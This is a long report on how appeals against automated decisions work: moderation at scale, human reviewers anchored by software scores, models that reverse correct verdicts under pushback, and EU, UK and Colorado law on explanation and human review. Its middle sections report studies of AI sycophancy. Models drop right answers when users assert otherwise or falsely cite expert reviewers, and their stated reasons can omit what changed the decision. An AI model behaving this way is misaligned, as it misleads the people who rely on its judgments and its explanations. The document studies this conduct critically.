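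If a platform keeps using prompts, Palla and colleagues suggest that it record every change to the wording and the reason for it. Without this record, staff reviewing a complaint may test the post against a prompt that the platform has rewritten since the original decision.

### The platforms' case

Users upload more than 100 million videos a day to TikTok, according to News Trends' *How AI helps TikTok moderate more than 100 million daily uploads*. If a person needed 30 seconds to review each one, TikTok would need about 104,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day. It is therefore impractical for people to make every initial moderation decision, whatever the appeals procedure.

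Speed also protects other users. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed cases in which platforms had left up posts reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. A Slovak group brought many disputes over posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. It reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. According to heise online, critics inside the company say it is moving too fast, that the models have hidden or blocked harmless posts, and that it lacks good measures of their performance. Meta rejects these criticisms.

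Even a low error rate produces many wrong removals at this scale. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* covers a TikTok report of 112 million removals in the EU. Automated systems made 93.8% of them, and TikTok says that 97.6% of those were accurate. The remaining 2.4% is about 2.5 million wrongly removed items. If TikTok counts removals that nobody appealed as accurate, the real number is higher.

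The Bluesky experiment is a more independent test. The table shows its results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts when the models had the full policy.

| System | Flagged posts that really broke the rules | Rule-breaking posts that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system, which combines older software with human moderators. On a score that combines both columns, Gemini 3.5 got 0.60 and Bluesky 0.22. The advantage comes entirely from finding more of the posts that broke the rules. Bluesky's system was safer for people who had done nothing wrong, since close to half of the posts Gemini 3.5 flagged were acceptable. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules, so the percentages are rough. Bluesky's system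 was also less precise than the table suggests. In a separate sample of 1,000 posts that it had labelled, the researchers considered 16% harmless.

### Whether appeals make moderation seem fair

The best-known experiment on whether a right of appeal makes users accept moderation more readily, even when they lose, found no such effect. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation in 2020, and none made users see the decisions as fairer than having no appeal. In their appeals, users disputed the decision itself, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A better form of appeal would not answer the last two objections.

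The experiment predates the Act and its outside bodies, which, unlike a platform's own appeal process, offer a decision by someone the platform doesn't employ. The evidence on how users feel about these decisions is so far anecdotal. Appeals Centre Europe gets messages every week from frustrated people, many of whom technically won. They asked for someone to look at their suspended account and received a default ruling in their favour, but the account stayed closed.

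## Who takes the second look: human reviewers and second models

When a user appeals an account suspension or a student appeals a mark, whether the second look catches a mistake depends on who reviews the decision and what they see before they decide. People who can see the software's answer tend to agree with it. Models often reverse themselves when somebody objects, whether or not the objection is right.

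### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates with the help of simulated software. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people for the next stage. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. Anyone who picked three of them had to favour one group. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuited and was there to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

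The software made no recommendations in the first round. Later it recommended one candidate from each group, leaned toward one group about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests, or recommended both candidates from one group. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant favoured the White candidates for a well-paid job.

| Software's recommendations | Participant favoured the White candidates |
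|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One from each group | 49% |
| White candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| Both White candidates | 90% |
| White candidates 26% of the time | 25% |
| Both of the other candidates | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, participants followed the most one-sided recommendations about 85% of the time.

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted a long way toward non-White candidates when the software recommended only them for well-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking an implicit association test first may have helped participants resist the software. This is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people connect racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it before choosing favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically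 significant. The test also seems to have changed which groups people preferred in general, so it may not have made them more resistant to the software.

The experiment probably overstates how far a reviewer would defer on appeal. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the software without choosing anyone worse, and nobody gave them a reason to doubt it, whereas an appeal usually does. The participants were also recruited online and weren't professional recruiters, and Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. But the same people had shown no significant racial preference in the first round, before they saw any recommendations.

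Psychologists call the influence of a first number on later estimates *anchoring*. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. They estimated 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. The effect also appears in courtroom sentencing and persists among experts. An earlier score can help raters with erratic judgment to calibrate, but only if that score was good, and an appeal disputes whether it was.

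Some systems make it especially easy for reviewers to agree with the model. *OASIS* (2026) describes an assessment platform where no score is final until an evaluator has reviewed it. The evaluator sees the model's score and reasoning, and can accept high-confidence scores in bulk, so a student's mark could pass this review without any person reading the answer.

### Reviewers who don't see it

In *blind review*, the reviewer judges the work without knowing the first result, and so can't be anchored by it. But people still disagree in their judgments, sometimes by a lot. A student who narrowly failed could pass on a blind re-mark just because somebody else read the paper.

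*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) collects several examples of inconsistent human marking. In one study, 28 people marked programming work with a shared rubric and showed almost no agreement, and individual markers were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail result in 25. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

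If a blind reviewer gives a different answer, that is some evidence that the first answer was wrong. The evidence is stronger for the kinds of work on which two people normally agree. They will agree more on whether a medical student named the right diagnosis than on the quality of an essay.

### Asking the same model to reconsider

The cheapest way to get a second look is to send the objection back to the model that made the decision. But that model may show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured how much this depends on the way an objection is presented. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers and presented the second model's answer to the first. They tested eight models this way, whose original answers were right about half the time.

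| How the other answer reached the model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side, in a new conversation | 56% | 31% |
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| Follow-up message asking it to assess the bare answer | 32% | 16% |
| Follow-up message stating "The answer should be" the other one | 93% | 76% |

The net benefit is the second-to-last column minus the last. Side-by-side judging had the largest, about 25 points, compared with 21 for the full reasoning and 17 for the blunt assertion. The first two rows used the same argument, so the higher rate of switching in the second came from presenting the argument as a user's objection. One model, GPT-4o-mini, instead switched more often when it saw the arguments together.

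In the last two rows, the message gave the model an answer without an argument. The models switched 24% of the time overall when the message politely asked for an assessment, and 85% of the time when it asserted the answer.

These figures come from questions where half the original answers were wrong, and an institution would hope to do better. If 1,000 people objected and the first decision was right in 900 of their cases, then at the rates in the table, blunt assertion would correct 93 wrong decisions and overturn about 680 right ones. Side-by-side judging would correct 56 and overturn 279, so five in six of its reversals would be mistakes. Real decisions would probably be more stable, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed. But an institution could learn very little from a high reversal rate about whether its appeals worked.

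If appeals went to a model in this way, insistent appellants would have an advantage. A student who insists that her essay deserves a First could do better than one who asks whether the mark might be checked, even if the second student is right. Fluency would probably help too. Among the formally worded objections, those with complete reasoning succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 43% for those with half the text cut out. An appellant who struggles to write a full argument in a second language could lose for that reason. This is an inference, because the objections in the experiment came from other models, not real appellants. Better arguments did have some advantage. In a sample of 319 cases, the objections that succeeded were on average slightly better reasoned than the answers they replaced.

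Newer models share this weakness to very different degrees. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. The researchers chose items on which a judge was likely to be unsure. Repeating the request, or changing it trivially, altered only 2% to 9% of the verdicts. A single scripted objection changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude 4.6 Opus changed its verdicts least when asked again but was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure. The most effective opening was a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the verdict.

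Where the right answer was known, pressure moved verdicts away from it much more often than toward it. Kim and Khashabi had found a net benefit, but their models started out wrong half the time. A judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts that pressure can overturn, so the two results are compatible.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, citing the authority of outside experts reversed more decisions than giving reasons did. The models then often wrote new justifications that had little in common with the old ones. Someone who wins an appeal this way can't assume the new reasons identify what went wrong the first time.

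Experiments closer to a dispute over a grade had similar results. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested eleven models in simulated conversations about school mathematics. After answering correctly, a model was especially likely to switch to a wrong answer if the student invoked an authority, while objections with reasoning did the least harm. The models also tended to find misconceptions in correct reasoning when the student expressed doubt about it, which puts hesitant students at a disadvantage. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, found that mentioning a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's models by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by as much. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, answered two models' criticisms of conference papers with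 confident replies that contained no evidence. The scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none.

A developer could train a model to resist rebuttals, but a model that resists too much is no better for an appellant with a good case than a compliant one is for everyone else. According to *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 models gave way less than earlier ones but sometimes stubbornly kept a wrong answer. The test covered only two physics problems.

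Human reviewers also change their minds when people object. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that in 29.7% of the peer reviews in its data, the reviewer changed the overall score after the researchers replied, usually by half a point. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), which covers a machine learning conference, links replies backed by evidence to higher scores and vague or evasive replies to unchanged ones, which is roughly how an appeal should work. But the paper also links score increases to bare statements of agreement or disagreement and to the scores other reviewers had given.

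### Asking a different model

A different model has no earlier answer of its own to repeat or reverse, but it is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one model gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a second model is equally accurate. The table compares two possibilities.

| | Unrelated errors | Closely related errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors that the second repeats | 40 | 160 |
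| First model's errors that the second gets right | 160 | 40 |
| First model's right decisions that the second gets wrong | 160 | 40 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong when the two agree | 6% | 17% |

The first model alone is wrong 20% of the time. If a second model with unrelated errors agrees with it, the risk of error drops to 6%. If the errors are closely related, as they were among the models that marked the university assignments, agreement lowers the risk only to 17%. In both columns, the second model is right in exactly half of the disputed cases, so disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Replacing the first answer with the second would change hundreds of results in the left-hand column without making the decisions more accurate overall.

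Something close to this happened with real data from Kapetanovic and colleagues. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had sorted 441 marketing messages into three classes by whether they complied with the rules. Compared with the correct labels, which people had supplied, it was right on 219 messages and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged all the messages without seeing the first model's labels. It corrected 48 of the errors and repeated the same wrong label on 146, but it also mislabelled 52 messages that Llama-3-8B had labelled correctly. Replacing all the old labels with GPT-4.1's would have left 215 messages correctly labelled, four fewer than before. Both models were poor at this task, and a better second model would do more good.

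GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors without seeing the old label, but only 25 when it was shown the label. In a separate test on messages that Llama had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each message and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1 gave that wrong label to 17 of the 167 messages it would otherwise have judged correctly. Warning it to disregard earlier results prevented the overall loss of accuracy in this second test, but in the first test the warned model still corrected fewer errors than it did without the label.

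An earlier score can also anchor a new one. When the researchers attached a random low score to texts of reasonable quality and presented it as an earlier evaluation, seven of eight models scored the texts lower than they did without it. The largest average drop was 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 5. The simplest safeguard is to leave the earlier result out of the material given to the second reviewer.

Deleting the score may not be enough if the second look happens in a conversation that already contains other judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model assessed many criticisms of the same scientific paper, and its early judgments seemed to carry over to later, similar points. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared marking each submission in a fresh session with marking them one after another in the same chat. By its broadest measure of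 accuracy, 42% of the marks given in fresh sessions were close enough to the human marks to count as accurate, compared with 25% to 33% of those given in the same chat.

A different model can still be good at finding faults in the system as a whole. Challen and Zilles ran typed oral exams in a class of eleven, with one copy of GPT-5.2 asking the questions and another grading the answers on four levels. A different model then reviewed all the transcripts, and the researchers read some of them themselves. From these reviews, they learned that they had to make sure students got credit only for their own ideas, not for those the questioning model had supplied. That correction would help every later student, rather than just one student whose grade was changed.

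### Panels of models

An institution could ask several models and take a vote or an average, but the results so far are mixed. In *GradeLegal* (2026), combinations of freely downloadable models marked German law exams better than their best member did alone. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* found that simple averaging didn't fix unreliable marks.

A panel made of copies of one model offers little variety. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) used two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini as graders and a third as judge. On the quality of students' solutions, the panel agreed with a graduate teaching assistant 67% of the time, while two human assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. The panel often found the same mistakes as the humans but took off more marks for them. It also took off marks for leaving out steps that the course allowed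 students to skip, and sometimes for solving a problem differently from the instructor. A fourth copy would very likely do the same, whereas a teaching assistant who knew the course could quickly correct these deductions.

The average also depends on which models are on the panel. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose marks tracked human marks equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Most of the removable error disappeared when a model's scores were compared with human marks on 30 to 100 essays and adjusted for the difference. This requires human markers, but far fewer than marking every essay by hand.

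Panels of models may be more useful for deciding which cases need a human reviewer. In *Jagged Judges*, initial agreement among a group of models was the best low-compute predictor of which verdicts would later change under pressure. A split vote would therefore be a good reason to send a case to a person. Models with related errors can all be wrong together, so even a unanimous vote would be a poor reason to refuse an appeal.

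### What each design can correct

The table compares four ways of taking a second look. The middle columns are partly inferred because the experiments behind them mostly concern first decisions, not appeals.

| Design | Errors it can correct | Errors it may leave | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human re-marking | A model's consistent habits, such as marking excellent work too low | Errors that only the appellant's explanation would reveal | How far human markers disagree with each other |
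| Human review with the score visible | A specific mistake that somebody points out, such as a missing document | Plausible judgments that the reviewer would not have reached alone | How far people follow biased recommendations when hiring |
| Fresh model shown both sides' arguments | A first decision with weak reasoning | Errors that both models share, and good cases that are badly argued | Multiple-choice questions with known answers |
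| Panel of models | Chance variation, and the oddities of one model | Errors that the members share | Agreement with human marks on exams |

Which human design is better depends on the dispute. A blind marker is the natural choice for a psychology student who thinks her essay deserved a First. But if a benefits ruling overlooked a letter from the claimant's employer, a new reader who doesn't know about the objection might overlook the letter too. The claimant needs someone to read the ruling alongside the letter. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) proposes a narrow form of this for exams, in which a student appeals the grade for one exchange and the instructor rereads that exchange before upholding or overruling it. The paper doesn't test the proposal, but a single exchange is at least short enough for the instructor to read properly.

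A reviewer could also do both in turn, writing down her own judgment before opening the machine's score and the appellant's objection. This should preserve her independent view and would leave a record of whether the machine's score changed it. That too is an inference. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. In that study, people reviewed 60 AI-generated product ads with the software's findings hidden. But only two people did these reviews, and one of them had also reviewed ads with the findings visible, so the experiment is weak evidence about appeals.

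The side-by-side experiment doesn't resolve one problem with using a fresh model. To weigh both sides' arguments, the fresh model has to read the first model's reasons. Those normally reveal the first result, and that kind of information made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct errors. An institution could remove the score and present the two arguments without saying which came from the software. Even then, the fresh model might be comparing a few hesitant sentences from the appellant with several fluent paragraphs from the first model.

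Researchers could compare all four designs using existing material. Castleman and colleagues have pairs of résumés constructed so that one candidate is better qualified. Reviewers of each kind could receive the same mixture of right and wrong choices, each with an objection from the losing candidate. The researchers would have to count both the wrong choices that each design corrected and the right ones it overturned, since in the marketing messages the overturned right choices cancelled out the corrections.

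## European rights to an explanation and to human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, sometimes gives people the right to have a human reconsider a judgment made by software. It covers software of every kind, so it applies equally to model evaluators and older credit-scoring programs.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that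 relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't specify what the human reviewer must read or when the reviewer must change the result.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences for them. The request goes to the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how the person's data is used. The controller normally has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex.

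### When a score counts as the decision

A company that scores job applicants can argue that the employer makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, telling her that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data and for the removal of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

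The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected that last argument. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that a score can itself be the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

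The judgment also relies on a practical argument. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scores because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained them because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated them.

The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The German court seriously doubted that the exception for national law applied, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

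How far this helps a job applicant depends on how recruiters use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the result in SCHUFA rests on a finding of fact about the banks' behaviour. An applicant would need a similar finding about the employer, and the refusal rate for low scorers would be a poor guide in hiring. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 1,000 applicants, and a model gives half of the applicants a low score. If 25 of the interviews go to low scorers, the employer has rejected 95% of both low and high scorers, so the score made no visible difference. If only one interview goes to a low scorer, the score probably mattered a lot.

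Even then, the recruiter might have read every application and independently reached the same result as the model. Records of which applications the recruiter opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of whether the recruiter made the decision. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues made the final choice themselves but still tended to follow the software, so a recruiter's name on the rejection doesn't prove that the recruiter decided.

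SCHUFA also involved three parties, and the argument about a gap in protection is weaker when an employer runs the language model itself, because the employer then has both the score and the means to investigate it. An applicant could still argue that the recruiter's part was a formality and the decision was solely automated in practice. An outside platform that does the scoring may be acting only on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer is the controller and has to answer the applicant. Talenteria's position that employers remain responsible for their decisions suggests this arrangement.

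### What the company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit inadequate in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not given CK a proper explanation. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more. She went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to work out what a proper explanation would contain. The expert said it should include, among other things, her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that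 received the same value. To let her check the explanation, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and detailed enough to show which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither would help an ordinary person understand the decision. The Court added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

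For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. She has a separate right to see the data and check that it is correct. This right covers the profile the agency actually sent to the phone company. If that profile differed from the one the agency showed her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

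A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

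This procedure is also a way to test whether an explanation is true. CK did not win an automatic right to other customers' scores, but a judge can examine such material and disclose all or part of it. An explanation alone would not have been enough for her, since the first one she received contradicted the facts.

### What an employer would have to tell an applicant

Article 22 applies most clearly when, for example, an employer's language model ranks a candidate 140th and the employer rejects everyone below 50th without a person reading the applications. No court appears to have applied the two judgments to a language model, so the table is an inference from what those judgments require of credit agencies.

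| What she could ask for | What the employer would have to provide | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | Her CV as the model received it, her answers, and anything taken from elsewhere | The employer may have kept only the original file |
| The result | Her score, rank and any labels | Her rank depends on other people's applications |
| The procedure | The criteria, the cut-off and what any recruiter did | The platform may call its prompt a trade secret |
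| The reasons for her rank | What actually counted for or against her | The model's written reasons may leave out a cause |
| What would have changed it | Which differences in her application would have mattered | The answer may vary between runs |

The prompt is usually in ordinary language, which makes it more useful than a credit formula and weakens the Court's objection to formulas. A candidate could see from it that the model was looking for seven years of experience when the advert asked for three. A platform that wanted to keep the wording secret would have to let an authority or court examine it. But the prompt doesn't show how the model interpreted the instructions, or whether something else in the CV affected the score.

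The requirement in the fourth row is the hardest to satisfy. The Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which in effect means a faithful one, and the résumé experiments showed that a model's stated reasons can omit what changed its decision. An employer that only forwarded the model's own summary would therefore be taking a legal risk. The employer could not defend itself by arguing that language models are too complex for anyone to fully understand.

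The employer could give a more defensible answer by testing the model. It could run the application ten times as the candidate sent it and ten times with one detail changed. If the model placed her in the top 50 twice in the original runs and nine times after the employer added a project management certificate, the certificate very probably mattered. The original runs would also show that her rejection depended partly on chance, and she could use that to contest it. The judgment doesn't clearly require an employer to run such tests, but it is hard to see how else the employer could support a claim about what the model actually applied.

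An employer can also avoid many of these duties by having a recruiter make a real decision. Article 22 then no longer applies, and the duty to explain the system's logic is much less certain. The applicant can still ask for her personal data, which should include the score.

Employers who automate rejections need one of the exceptions, and consent is a doubtful one because someone who needs a job is in a weak position to refuse. The contract exception is more promising. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer gets an exceptionally large number of applications. The employer would then have to provide human intervention to any rejected applicant who asked for it.

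Enforcement is slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, and her case then had to go back to Vienna. A job applicant who had to fight that long would get an explanation years after someone else had been hired.

### Whether this is a right to an explanation

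Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the decision made about them or only to a general description of the system. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case against a right to have individual decisions explained in 2017. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, and recitals can't create rights by themselves. Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest, but not explanation. They also noted that "meaningful information about the logic involved" appears in two other articles, which set out what companies must disclose when they collect data. No decision has been made at that stage, so the phrase could refer only to how the system works in general.

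Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it enables the person to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

The CJEU has largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It said the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court used the recital to interpret Article 15 and found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. It is now hard to argue that a company need only describe its system in general terms.

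The judgment is less clear about how much the explanation must contain. The Court suggests that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which is better suited to recourse than to contesting an error. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations give weak grounds for overturning a decision, even when the explanations look absurd. If a model rejected a candidate but would have accepted her had she written "managed" instead of "led", it almost certainly made a mistake about one version of the CV. But the mistake could be accepting the version with "managed", in which case her rejection was right.

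They identify three kinds of evidence that should make a decision maker reverse itself by its own standards, and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to them. The first is incorrect information about the person. The GDPR gives her strong rights here, because she can see her data and have it corrected. The second is decisive evidence that the system overlooked, such as proof that she has already done the same job well. She can present it under the right to express her point of view, at least when Article 22 applies. The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models reach different decisions about her. This may be the hardest evidence for an applicant to get, because neither judgment clearly obliges an employer to run a second model and compare the results.

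### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 86 fills part of the gap in protection for people when a human makes the final decision. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it covers a recruiter's use of a model's ranking to choose whom to interview.

The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing job applicants, evaluating students' work and helping public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. It does not include ordinary content moderation, which users can challenge through the complaint procedure in the Digital Services Act.

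Anyone subject to such a decision can request an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She asks the *deployer*, the organisation using the system. In hiring, this is the employer rather than the platform. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

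This could be much less than Article 15(1)(h) requires. An employer might explain that a model ranked the candidates, that a recruiter read the top 50, and that the recruiter preferred people with experience in banking. The applicant would learn what role the model played, but not necessarily why it ranked her 140th. Article 86 also gives her no right to a human review or a new decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR takes priority. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. The authority uses complaints in its supervision but doesn't have to rule on the complainant's own case.

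### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponement applies to specific sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86.

| Provision | Place in the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk | Chapter III, Section 1 | December 2, 2027 |
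| Deployer's duty to tell people that it uses such a system | Chapter III, Section 3 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | August 2, 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Chapter IX, Section 4 | August 2, 2026 |

The last date follows from the Act's general starting date, which the amendment did not move, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm A&O Shearman, also treats August 2, 2026 as the start for everything not already in force or postponed. The reasons for the delay support this reading too, because lawmakers wanted to wait for technical standards and national authorities, and an employer doesn't need a technical standard to explain its own decision.

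An employer could still make a plausible argument for refusing a request today. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so the employer could argue that no system legally has that status yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have added the right to the postponed sections if they had wanted to delay it.

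A transitional rule creates a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes employers that use the systems. Read literally, this rule would exempt every recruitment system now in use from Article 86 until December 2027, and for longer if its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

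The amendment's recitals suggest a narrower purpose. They describe the rule as giving providers time and letting them keep selling an existing design without new certification, which has little to do with answering a rejected applicant's questions. But the article's wording is broad, and a recital can't override it. The right therefore starts in August 2026, but there is serious doubt about whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027.

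Some platforms, such as Talenteria, replace the language model behind their scores from time to time. If a court treats a new model as a significant change in design, these platforms could lose the exemption soon after December 2027.

In the meantime, the postponed duty to inform people may matter more than the legal dispute, because an applicant who doesn't know that a model ranked her has no reason to ask for an explanation under Article 86.

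### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission published a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, together with the one that became the AI Act amendment. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would have made automated rejections easier to justify.

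Governments seem to have been unwilling to go that far. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The proposal was still a draft in late May, when the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) went to a meeting of national officials. It also needs the European Parliament's agreement. The original Article 22 therefore very probably still applies, and the AI Act amendment adopted in July did not change it.

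### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

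The British safeguards are close to the European ones. The company must give people information about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply whatever the company's legal ground for automating the decision, so a British applicant may find it easier than an EU applicant to know which safeguards she is entitled to.

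The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no *meaningful human involvement*. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This raises a question much like the one in SCHUFA, about how much the recruiter relied on the score. British courts may take SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet into account but don't have to follow them, because both judgments came after the UK had left the EU.

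The ICO, the UK regulator, has long advised that a decision is not solely automated if somebody weighs up the software's result and has discretion to change it before it takes effect. Simply applying the result is not enough. The ICO put this guidance under review when the Act passed, so newer versions may set a different test. If a screening tool scores CVs and sends out the rejections by itself, the applicants should be able to have a person review the decision, but the employer no longer has to show that it needed to automate it.

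## Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions

Colorado has also loosened its rules on automated decisions, before any company had to follow the stricter version. The new law entitles a rejected job applicant to an explanation of the software's role in the decision and, within limits, to a human review. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and covers both language models and older software.

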